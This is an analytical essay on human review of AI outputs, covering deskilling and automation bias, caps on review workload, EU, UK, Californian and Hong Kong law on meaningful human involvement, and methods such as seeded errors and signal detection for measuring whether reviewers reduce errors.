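That developer was unfamiliar with one program, but someone who reviews for years without doing the work may lose the skill to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about the operators of automated plants and aircraft. Automation takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice and leaves them to monitor the system and step in when it fails. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more the system can do, the less prepared the operator is to intervene when it matters most.

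Reviewers may get worse at recognising mistakes if they stop doing the work themselves, because the two may take some of the same skill. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, raises the question of when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them will lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The article has no measurements of such lawyers, and a person may keep the ability to spot a bad contract for longer than the ability to draft a good one.

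The most discussed measurements come from a colonoscopy study that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, to learn how well doctors did without it once they were used to it. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

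| Period | AI used in the examination? | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | No | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | Yes | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If the AI caused the drop, they became worse at finding adenomas within a few months.

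The study was observational, however, and other things changed between the two periods. The patients were different, and the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything. The number of examinations in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more hurried.

The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Trials generally find that AI helps doctors detect more polyps, but here the rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it. This suggests something besides the doctors' skill had changed, perhaps the mix of patients or the pace of work. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have been waiting for prompts that no longer came. That would be closer to automation bias than to lost skill, and it might disappear sooner.

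The evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Because these developers were learners, the result doesn't show that AI makes experts lose their skills. But it is still a concern for an organisation that gives its junior staff AI tools and expects them to become its reviewers.

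A heavy workload makes the problem harder to fix, because a reviewer with 400 items a day has no time to do some of the work herself for practice.

### Limiting what reaches the reviewer

An organisation with too much to review can hire more people, but Naito shows that this may not help for long. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys about 2.6 years:

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6

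Better models may not solve the problem. If AI triples the number of applications and halves the share that contain a harmful error, the number with such an error still rises by half. Reviewers would have to catch a larger share of these errors, with less time for each application, to keep the number they miss from rising.

Naito therefore proposes to limit the flow of items to reviewers. The proposal is for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals. It has four parts:

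- The institution caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week.
- Each person, after proving their identity, may send a limited number of submissions directly to the queue.
- Software estimates how much work a submission will cause from things it can count, such as pages, claims and references.
- A submission that is unusually large, or over the person's limit, has to wait before it joins the queue.

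The software counts features instead of judging content because an AI judge could make the same mistakes the review is meant to catch, and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to protect. It compares each count with the median for past submissions and multiplies the ratios, ignoring any count below the median. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual pages, claims and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Nobody has yet shown that such a score predicts review time.

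The cap protects the time for each review, but it doesn't keep the queue short. If the reviewer from the start of this section properly checks 96 of the 400 items that arrive each day, the backlog grows by 304 a day. After 20 working days it contains 6,080 items, and a new arrival has to wait about 63 working days:

6,080 / 96 ≈ 63

A newsletter about a spring sale would be worthless by then, and someone waiting for a benefit decision might be unable to pay the rent. For patents, Naito would record the legal date on the day of filing so that the applicant doesn't lose priority, but recording the date wouldn't help someone who needs benefit money now.

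To keep the backlog from growing forever, the institution has to accept fewer submissions. Naito's example is supervised waiting, in which an applicant spends two hours at an office for an ordinary excess submission and up to eight times as long for one that is eight times over the threshold. The waiting makes it harder to flood the queue with thousands of AI-written applications. It is also hardest on people with disabilities and people who live far away, while a rich company can pay somebody to wait. Naito offers it only as proof that such a limit is possible and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

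No institution has tried the full design. In Naito's simulation, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but that result depends on assumptions nobody has measured. If applicants learn to get around the size score within about six years, the advantage disappears in most runs. Even with the limits, reviewers in the typical run could not handle half of the demand in year ten, compared with 82% without the limits.

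Limits on the number of submissions are the more robust part. The preprint server arXiv has limited each person to two papers per month since 2026. But people may respond by putting more into each submission, which raises L while V stays the same.

A company that runs its own model has a simpler option than a patent office, because it decides how many items the model produces. The retailer could send fewer mailings, or have software check the recipients to reduce the employee's work on each one. If it does neither, it can still cap her reviewing time and let the queue grow. The delay would annoy the sales team, but they would at least know that 304 items a day were waiting for a check, whereas without a cap those items go out with her approval.

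## What the law counts as real human involvement

Adding a reviewer can change which legal rules apply to a decision. European data protection law allows a bank's software to refuse a loan by itself only in limited circumstances, and gives the applicant extra rights when it does. If an employee makes the decision with the software's help, those rules don't apply. A bank may therefore have a reason to pay an employee to confirm every refusal, even if she never disagrees with the software. Regulators and judges have tried to prevent this by examining what the person actually contributes.

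### The ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
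- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent for an automated decision must let the person affected ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This intervention is a remedy for a decision the software has already made, whereas human involvement before the decision can keep it outside Article 22.

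The European data protection authorities' guidelines, last revised in 2018, set conditions for human involvement to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* explains that an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them doesn't count as human involvement.

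*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, offers a more practical list of what it would look at: the reviewer's authority, training and independence, and whether she has the necessary information, tools and time. Its example is a person who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day. In an eight-hour day she would need to read about 21 pages a minute, so real supervision would be impossible whatever her job title. The reviewer in the last section, who had 72 seconds for a five-minute check, would have the same problem.

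In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing text applies until the two sides reach a deal.

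### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU's 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the individual factors or their weights. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

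The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the lender would owe applicants an explanation of a score it didn't understand, while SCHUFA, which did understand it, would owe them nothing.

The ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU set no percentage and didn't specify what a bank employee would have to do. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as covering a score that decisively shapes the outcome even when the person responsible has real power to decide differently.

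This reading could also cover careful reviewers. Suppose a loan officer reads 1,000 files with low scores and refuses 970. She may have had good reasons every time, but her figures look the same as those of a colleague who never opened a file, and they may be enough to bring the score under Article 22. The ruling also means that a company selling AI recommendations may legally be making the decision if its customers nearly always follow them on something as important as a loan.

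### Judges who asked what the reviewers did

Few judgments have depended on whether a human review was genuine. The clearest is from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled in April 2023 on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had investigated the signals from its software. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. They treated the deactivations as automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to information about the logic behind them.

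The two courts disagreed about whether Uber's account was good enough, and the appeal court put the burden of proof on the company. An organisation in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did in the individual case, as a description of the procedure they were supposed to follow may not be enough.

Austrian courts also disagreed about whether it was enough for a person to have the final say. The country's public employment service planned to help counsellors decide what support to offer jobseekers by using software that estimated their chances of finding work. The data protection authority stopped the project in 2020, but a court lifted the ban because the counsellors would make the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and asked how far the estimate would determine what the counsellors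 did.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias.

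Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring are high-risk, and the European Commission has estimated that high-risk systems make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market.

None of these duties applies yet. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 29 June 2026. According to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those used as safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

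The Act divides the work awkwardly, because the provider controls the screen and the instructions while the deployer decides how many items each reviewer gets. If a reviewer gets 400 items a day, the provider can warn her about automation bias but can't give her more time to act on the warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to deal with automation bias where they control its causes. This seems right, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

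They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat displaying a notice as enough to meet the duty. They argue that it isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider might also show too many warnings about the system, which would encourage reviewers to reject correct outputs and so harm the deployer and the people affected.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained how to provide a competent overseer or how to enforce the requirement. The Act allows substantial fines, but proving a breach will be difficult. One wrong approval doesn't show automation bias, because an unbiased reviewer also makes mistakes. Repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could study the training materials or check time stamps for suspiciously fast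 decisions. An average of 1.2 seconds per decision, as at Cigna, would be easy to interpret, but most cases will be less obvious.

It is sometimes unclear what the reviewer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system misses the target, but with so few candidates a reviewer might reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so a court couldn't simply use the provider's target to decide whether the reviewer had deferred too much to the system.

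Human review can also help take a system out of the high-risk category. One exception covers systems that look for patterns in earlier decisions and aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and the exception sets no standard for what the reviewer must do. It doesn't cover systems that profile people, which limits the harm it can cause.

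### The United Kingdom, California and Hong Kong

Outside the EU, the rules differ in what they expect of a reviewer and in what an organisation gains by having one.

| Rule | Decisions or outputs covered | What the person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Have "meaningful" involvement, judged partly by how far profiling led to the decision | In force |
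| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | In force since January 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Hong Kong securities regulator's circular on generative AI | Investment advice, recommendations and research, which it treats as high-risk | Check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user | In effect since November 2024 |

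The UK has replaced the general ban in its version of Article 22 with a rule that lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British company therefore gains less from a nominal reviewer than an EU company does, because the reviewer would help it avoid only these safeguards rather than a ban.

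The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in any detail, though ministers can add rules on what counts. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is more specific in its guidance, *Human review*. It expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, keep them independent and record each time they override the AI, with reasons. The ICO attributes review that isn't meaningful to automation bias or to systems that are hard to interpret. It doesn't cover the retailer's problem, where the employee had nothing in front of her that could have revealed the mistake.

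California's definition is the most precise. If a reviewer meets all three of its conditions, the business isn't using automated decision-making technology under the rules, so it doesn't have to notify people in advance or let them opt out. The requirement to analyse "other relevant information" is useful because a person who only reads the model's output can't meet it.

### Would these rules have stopped the mailing?

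Most of these rules wouldn't have applied to the retailer's newsletter about a spring sale. Sending someone a newsletter like that doesn't usually have a legal or similarly significant effect, so it falls outside Article 22 and the UK rules. The European guidelines mention possible exceptions, such as repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty. California excludes advertising from its significant decisions, and the AI Act doesn't treat an ordinary marketing tool as high-risk. The retailer still broke the law on marketing objections, and its employee's approval is no defence.

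The standards can still serve as a test of her review. The table assumes that each of them applied to the mailing.

| Standard | Would checking only the wording be enough? | Would meeting the standard have revealed the opt-outs? |
|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | No, she should consider all relevant data | Yes, if that includes the suppression list |
| AI Act | Unclear, because the duties fall on the provider and the retailer | Only if they gave her the recipient check |
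| UK Act | Probably not | Depends on what "meaningful" requires |
| California's rules | No, she must also analyse other relevant information | Yes, if that includes the suppression list |
| Hong Kong's circular | Nearly, if she also checked the facts | No |

Hong Kong's circular is the only one of these texts written specifically for generative AI, but its review duty would have helped least at Meridian Bay, the simulated asset manager. An officer there could have verified every return, as the circular asks, and still let the emails go to the wrong people. It is unclear whether quarterly client updates count as one of the circular's high-risk uses. The circular also requires firms to validate and monitor their models, and a firm that tested how the agent chose recipients might have found the problem.

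The European and Californian standards are better because they direct the reviewer to information outside the output. But somebody has to decide what counts as "relevant" before the review starts. A retailer that thinks of review as proofreading will probably count only the price list and the customer's name. Its employee could then follow the procedure conscientiously and never see the suppression list.

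### Whether a duty to review can make things worse

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some emphasised officials' discretion, and others demanded meaningful human input. Green argued that all three approaches depend on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people do badly.

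He also argued that such policies can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that often misjudges claims. It would struggle to defend the software on its own merits, but it can say that an official always makes the final decision. The agency then gets to use the software, and people debate whether the official was careful enough instead of whether the software is good enough.

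Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get a chance to examine and approve the agency's justification.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) similarly warns that oversight in US states adopting human review obligations can become "procedural theater" if agencies measure speed but ignore whether officials still notice errors.

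When such a system fails, the reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out because the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve was still open.

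In a less clear-cut case from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have watched the road, so the blame was at least partly deserved. But US accident investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against operators becoming complacent about the automation. The retailer's employee has a better excuse than the driver, since looking harder at her screen wouldn't have helped. Marketing law holds the company responsible, but the company could still discipline her.

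Defenders of a duty to review can reply that it has benefits even when reviewers miss many errors. It can create a record, give people a way to contest a decision, and give someone the authority to stop the system.

The right to contest a decision is valuable, but Article 22 grants it for automated decisions. If an employee has confirmed the refusal of an application, the applicant may have no such right under that article. A weak review before the decision can therefore deprive people of a proper one afterwards, so the right to contest is a stronger argument for appeals to a human than for routine sign-off.

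A record that shows only who approved a decision and when mostly helps to find someone to blame. A log of what the reviewer opened, how long she took and why she overrode the system could help a driver challenge a deactivation. It might also protect a reviewer who never received the information she needed.

Authority to stop the system is the strongest of the three benefits, because it doesn't require the reviewer to find every error herself. If a customer complains after the first thousand messages, someone with that authority can stop the other seven thousand. Without a clear rule, the complaint may wait in an inbox while the mailing continues.

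These benefits are a reason to keep the duty, but they aren't the evidence Green demands. None of the rules above requires reviewers to catch a set share of errors. The ICO comes closest when it suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. This is only an option to consider, so an organisation can follow the ICO's main expectations without finding out whether its reviewers would stop a bad decision.

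## How to measure whether the reviewer adds anything

According to the EDPS, human oversight is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that definition, a reviewer adds something if fewer outputs are wrong with her review than without it. Measuring this takes some effort, because it can't be calculated from the approval rate, which is the easiest number to collect.

### Why an approval rate is uninformative

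ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, guidance from Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output. Suppose a reviewer approves 980 of 1,000 outputs and changes 20, an approval rate of 98%. Here are three situations that would produce this figure:

| Situation | Wrong outputs from the model | Wrong outputs she corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Wrong outputs after review |
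|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, perfect reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, reviewer who misses most errors | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Average model, reviewer who is always mistaken | 50 | 0 | 20 | 70 |

The approval rate depends on the model's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate and false override rate, so it can't determine those three rates on its own. A rise from 95% to 98% could mean that the model improved or that the reviewer stopped reading. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, likewise warn against confusing a strong model with "ceremonial review" when most outputs pass unchanged.

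According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and also can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. A high approval rate is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show on its own that the review is inadequate.

### The error rate after review

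Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Assume that the reviewer corrects every error she catches, and that every false override turns a correct output into a wrong one. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she introduces. Take a model with an error rate of 5% and a reviewer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs:

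0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.035 + 0.019 = 5.4%

If a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a reviewer corrects 150 of them (30%) but introduces 190 new ones, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.4%. The outputs would have been slightly better without her review. If she catches 60% of the model's errors instead and still introduces 190, the error rate falls to 3.9% and the review is worthwhile.

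Review lowers the error rate only if the result of the formula is smaller than e, which simplifies to

ec > (1 − e)f

To improve the output, the reviewer has to correct more errors than she introduces. If the model gets 5% of items wrong and she wrongly changes 2% of the items it got right, she needs to correct more than 38% of the model's errors.

If the model improves and the reviewer stays the same, the condition becomes harder to meet. There are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. The table keeps c at 60% and f at 2%:

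| Model's error rate | Error rate after review | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 18% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 38% |
| 3% | 3.1% | 65% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.4% | Impossible |

This reviewer introduces more errors than she fixes when the model's error rate is below about 3.2%. At 1%, even a reviewer who caught every error would do so if she still spoiled 2% of the correct outputs.

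A reviewer who trusts the model more will probably change less, so f may fall. If it fell to 0.5%, a catch rate of 50% would be enough at an error rate of 1%. But her catch rate may fall too, since people miss a larger share of rare errors.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the retailer's employee wrongly removes a customer from a mailing, the company may lose a sale, but if she leaves in someone who has opted out, it breaks the law. Multiplying ec by the harm of a missed error and (1 − e)f by the harm of a false override accounts for this difference. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false override, review at an error rate of 1% does more good than harm once the catch rate exceeds about 10%. That makes a decent case for keeping an imperfect reviewer on outputs where mistakes are serious, provided she can see those mistakes.

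### Seeded errors

To use the formula, an organisation needs to know c, and it can't get c from its ordinary records, because nobody records the errors that everyone missed. A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real items to test whether the reviewer finds it. The retailer could run such a test like this:

1. List the errors that would do harm, whether or not the reviewer's checklist mentions them. The list might include a misprint, an expired discount, the wrong loyalty points and a recipient who has opted out.
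2. Take mailings that somebody has already checked thoroughly and put one error in each. For an opt-out, add an address that the company owns to both the suppression list and the recipient list, so that no real person receives anything if the test goes wrong.
3. Mix these mailings into the ordinary queue at irregular intervals, with nothing to distinguish them.
4. Set the software to hold every seeded mailing after the reviewer's decision, even if she approves it.
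5. Record what she did with each one, and count the results separately for each kind of error.
6. Show her the errors she missed.

The first step matters most because if the retailer takes its seeds from the checklist, it will learn only how well the employee checks the items on it. She could find every misprint and expired discount and get an excellent score without ever opening the suppression list.

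Suppose she finds 12 of 40 seeded errors, which is 30%. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. That range includes the 38% she needs to break even in the example above, so the test can't show whether she helps or harms. If she found 60 of 200, the interval would be about 24% to 37%, and the retailer could be fairly confident that she falls short.

The total can also be misleading. If 30 of the 40 seeded errors were mistakes in the text and 10 were opt-outs, and she found 12 text errors and no opt-outs, her catch rate would be 40% for text errors and zero for opt-outs. Missing all ten opt-outs is still compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 28%, but it is a good reason to look at her screen. And if most real errors are opt-outs, her catch rate for real errors is much lower than the 30% she scored on the seeded ones, because the retailer seeded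 too few opt-outs relative to text errors.

The retailer can't measure f from seeded errors alone. It also needs items it knows are correct, preferably including some that look odd, such as an unusually large discount that the sales director approved.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested people this way for many years. A system called threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer spots it, the system tells them it was a test. Many countries require TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

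At one European airport, officers found 88% of the projected items. The rate for real weapons is probably lower, because some of the test images were unconvincing. When 51 officers rated 600 of them, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through other objects in the bag, and some were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags and suitcases (8%).

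Unrealistic seeds matter less for comparing people. Officers who do well on TIP also tend to do well on a separate certification test, so Riz à Porta and colleagues consider it a valid way to rank them. An organisation that seeds errors in AI output can likewise use the results to rank reviewers. But if the seeds are cruder than the model's own mistakes, the measured catch rate is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

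There is some evidence that TIP also improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that hadn't, and officers found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check much of this.

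Becker and colleagues' own experiments give cleaner evidence, but on a much simpler task. People searched screens of letters for a rare target, such as a T among Ls, and the researchers added screens that always contained a target. In one experiment with 81 people, these extra screens raised the share of targets found on the ordinary screens from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms remained very rare. The extra screens helped whether or not people were told afterwards if they had been right, although those who were told did better overall.

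The improvement was specific to what the researchers seeded. In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every extra screen contained the same target letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had been seeing most often, which may explain the difference.

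If this carries over to reviewing documents, a retailer that seeds only misprints may end up with an employee who is better at finding misprints but no better at finding opt-outs. That is far from certain, since the task was finding letters and a quarter of the screens in the two-letter experiment were seeds. No office would seed at that rate, so it should expect a smaller benefit. Seeding also affects the catch rate it is used to measure, because the reviewer expects errors, and the rate may drop if the programme ends.

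### Stricter or more perceptive

A reviewer's catch rate can go up because she has got better at spotting errors or because she now rejects more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

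Suppose every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs make her more suspicious on average, but the suspicion levels for wrong and correct outputs overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look strange. She rejects an output if her suspicion exceeds a certain level.

- **Sensitivity** is how far apart the two groups are, so it measures how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones.
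- **The criterion** is the level of suspicion at which she rejects. A stricter reviewer has a lower criterion.

If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, both quantities follow from c and f. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

sensitivity = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −z(f)

Both are in standard deviations, and the criterion counts upwards from the average correct output. For the reviewer who catches 30% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, sensitivity is −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53. The table shows two ways she could double her catch rate, with a model that is wrong 5% of the time:

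| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity | Criterion | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.4% |
| Stricter | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 11.5% |
| More perceptive | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.9% |

When the reviewer is stricter, she more than doubles the number of wrong outputs because she rejects so many good ones. A manager who looked only at seeded errors would miss this and think she did well in both cases.

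The distinction also helps interpret some of the earlier evidence. The sceptical participants in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment behaved like reviewers with a lower criterion for rejecting. They did better overall, but most of the values they judged were wrong, which favours anyone who rejects readily. The same habit could do harm with a model that is right 95% of the time.

Langer and colleagues treat oversight as both detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively. Telling a reviewer to be more careful may only lower her criterion. To raise her sensitivity, an organisation has to give her better evidence or more skill in using it. If she can't see the evidence at all, her sensitivity is zero, and she removes people who opted out at the same rate as people who didn't. With c equal to f, the break-even condition becomes e > 50%, so her changes would help only if most of the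 recipients were wrong.

Sensitivity can be hard to measure when false overrides are rare. Becker and colleagues had too few false alarms to calculate it, but they interpret their results as an improvement in sensitivity because people found more targets without raising more false alarms. An organisation whose reviewers reject very little will have the same problem.

### Time, overrides and second looks

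Seeding errors takes work, so organisations often look for a substitute in data they already have. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking review time and override rates alongside whether reviewers catch seeded errors, but they describe their indicators as illustrative and not validated.

Time per item is mainly useful for showing that no real review took place, since nobody can assess an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may be distracted, and earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues cite found that making people wait before they answered didn't stop them from missing rare targets. An average also hides how a reviewer divides her time. A mean of 35 seconds could come from spending ten minutes on each of 20 items and five seconds on each of the other 380, which may or may not be sensible.

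Speed is even worse as a target. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on automated comparisons of their income records. According to the EDPS, employees were supposed to check the notices, but performance targets rewarded issuing more notices over issuing accurate ones, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

**Override accuracy** is the share of a reviewer's changes that later prove right. Under the assumptions of the formula above, review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of the changes are right. The reviewer with a 30% catch rate in the original example scores 44%, and with a 60% catch rate she would score 61%. An organisation can therefore find out whether her changes do more good than harm without knowing how many errors she missed. It can't find out how much good she does, because someone who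 makes one correct change a year has a perfect score.

It may also be impossible to tell whether an override was right. If a loan officer overrules a recommendation to refuse and lends the money, the bank will eventually see whether the customer repays. If she overrules a recommendation to lend, the bank will never know whether the customer would have repaid. A bank that scores only the cases with a known outcome can therefore assess her decisions to lend against the recommendation, but not her decisions to refuse.

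For work that isn't urgent, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, to help detect automation bias. The organisation can then count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. These cases don't appear in an override log because the reviewer ends up agreeing with the system. The heart-sound trial suggested that this method is safer to use for measuring automation bias than for reducing it.

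**Re-review** means that a second reviewer checks a sample of the items the first reviewer approved. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the first reviewer corrects 15. If the second reviewer rechecks everything the first approved and finds the other 35 errors, the first reviewer's catch rate is 15/50, or 30%. If the second reviewer finds only 21, the catch rate appears to be 15/36, or 42%. If the second reviewer uses the same screen and checklist, and the 35 errors aren't visible there, it appears to be 100%. The second reviewer therefore needs access to the underlying records and ideally shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided.

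If an organisation has the resources for such a thorough check, it might as well keep the model's original outputs and check a random sample of them before and after review. The difference between the two error rates measures what the reviewer adds.

### Checking the arrangements around the reviewer

Some proposals from 2026 go beyond the individual reviewer. Konrad and colleagues want organisations to publish a measure they call Verification Coverage next to a model's capability scores. It applies to one use of a model, such as screening loan applications at a particular bank, and it has six components:

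| Component | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within what somebody authorised? |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs, and does the check still work as the model gets better? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would the organisation notice failures and changes after release? |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? |
| Contestability | Can people who are affected get reasons and appeal? |
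| Revocation readiness | Has the organisation decided in advance what would make it restrict or stop the system? |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single zero is enough to withhold authorisation. An average would let a bank offset a missing appeals process with excellent monitoring, which doesn't help an applicant who wants to appeal.

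Konrad and colleagues illustrate the idea by grading the rules in five sectors as high, medium or low on each component. Medicine scores well on authorisation but poorly on monitoring. A 2024 review they cite found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of performance after release. Criminal justice scores low on four components. Every sector has at least one low grade, so if "low" counts as zero, none of the five sets of rules would be enough by itself. The proposal doesn't explain how to turn "medium" into 0 or 1, which is an important omission.

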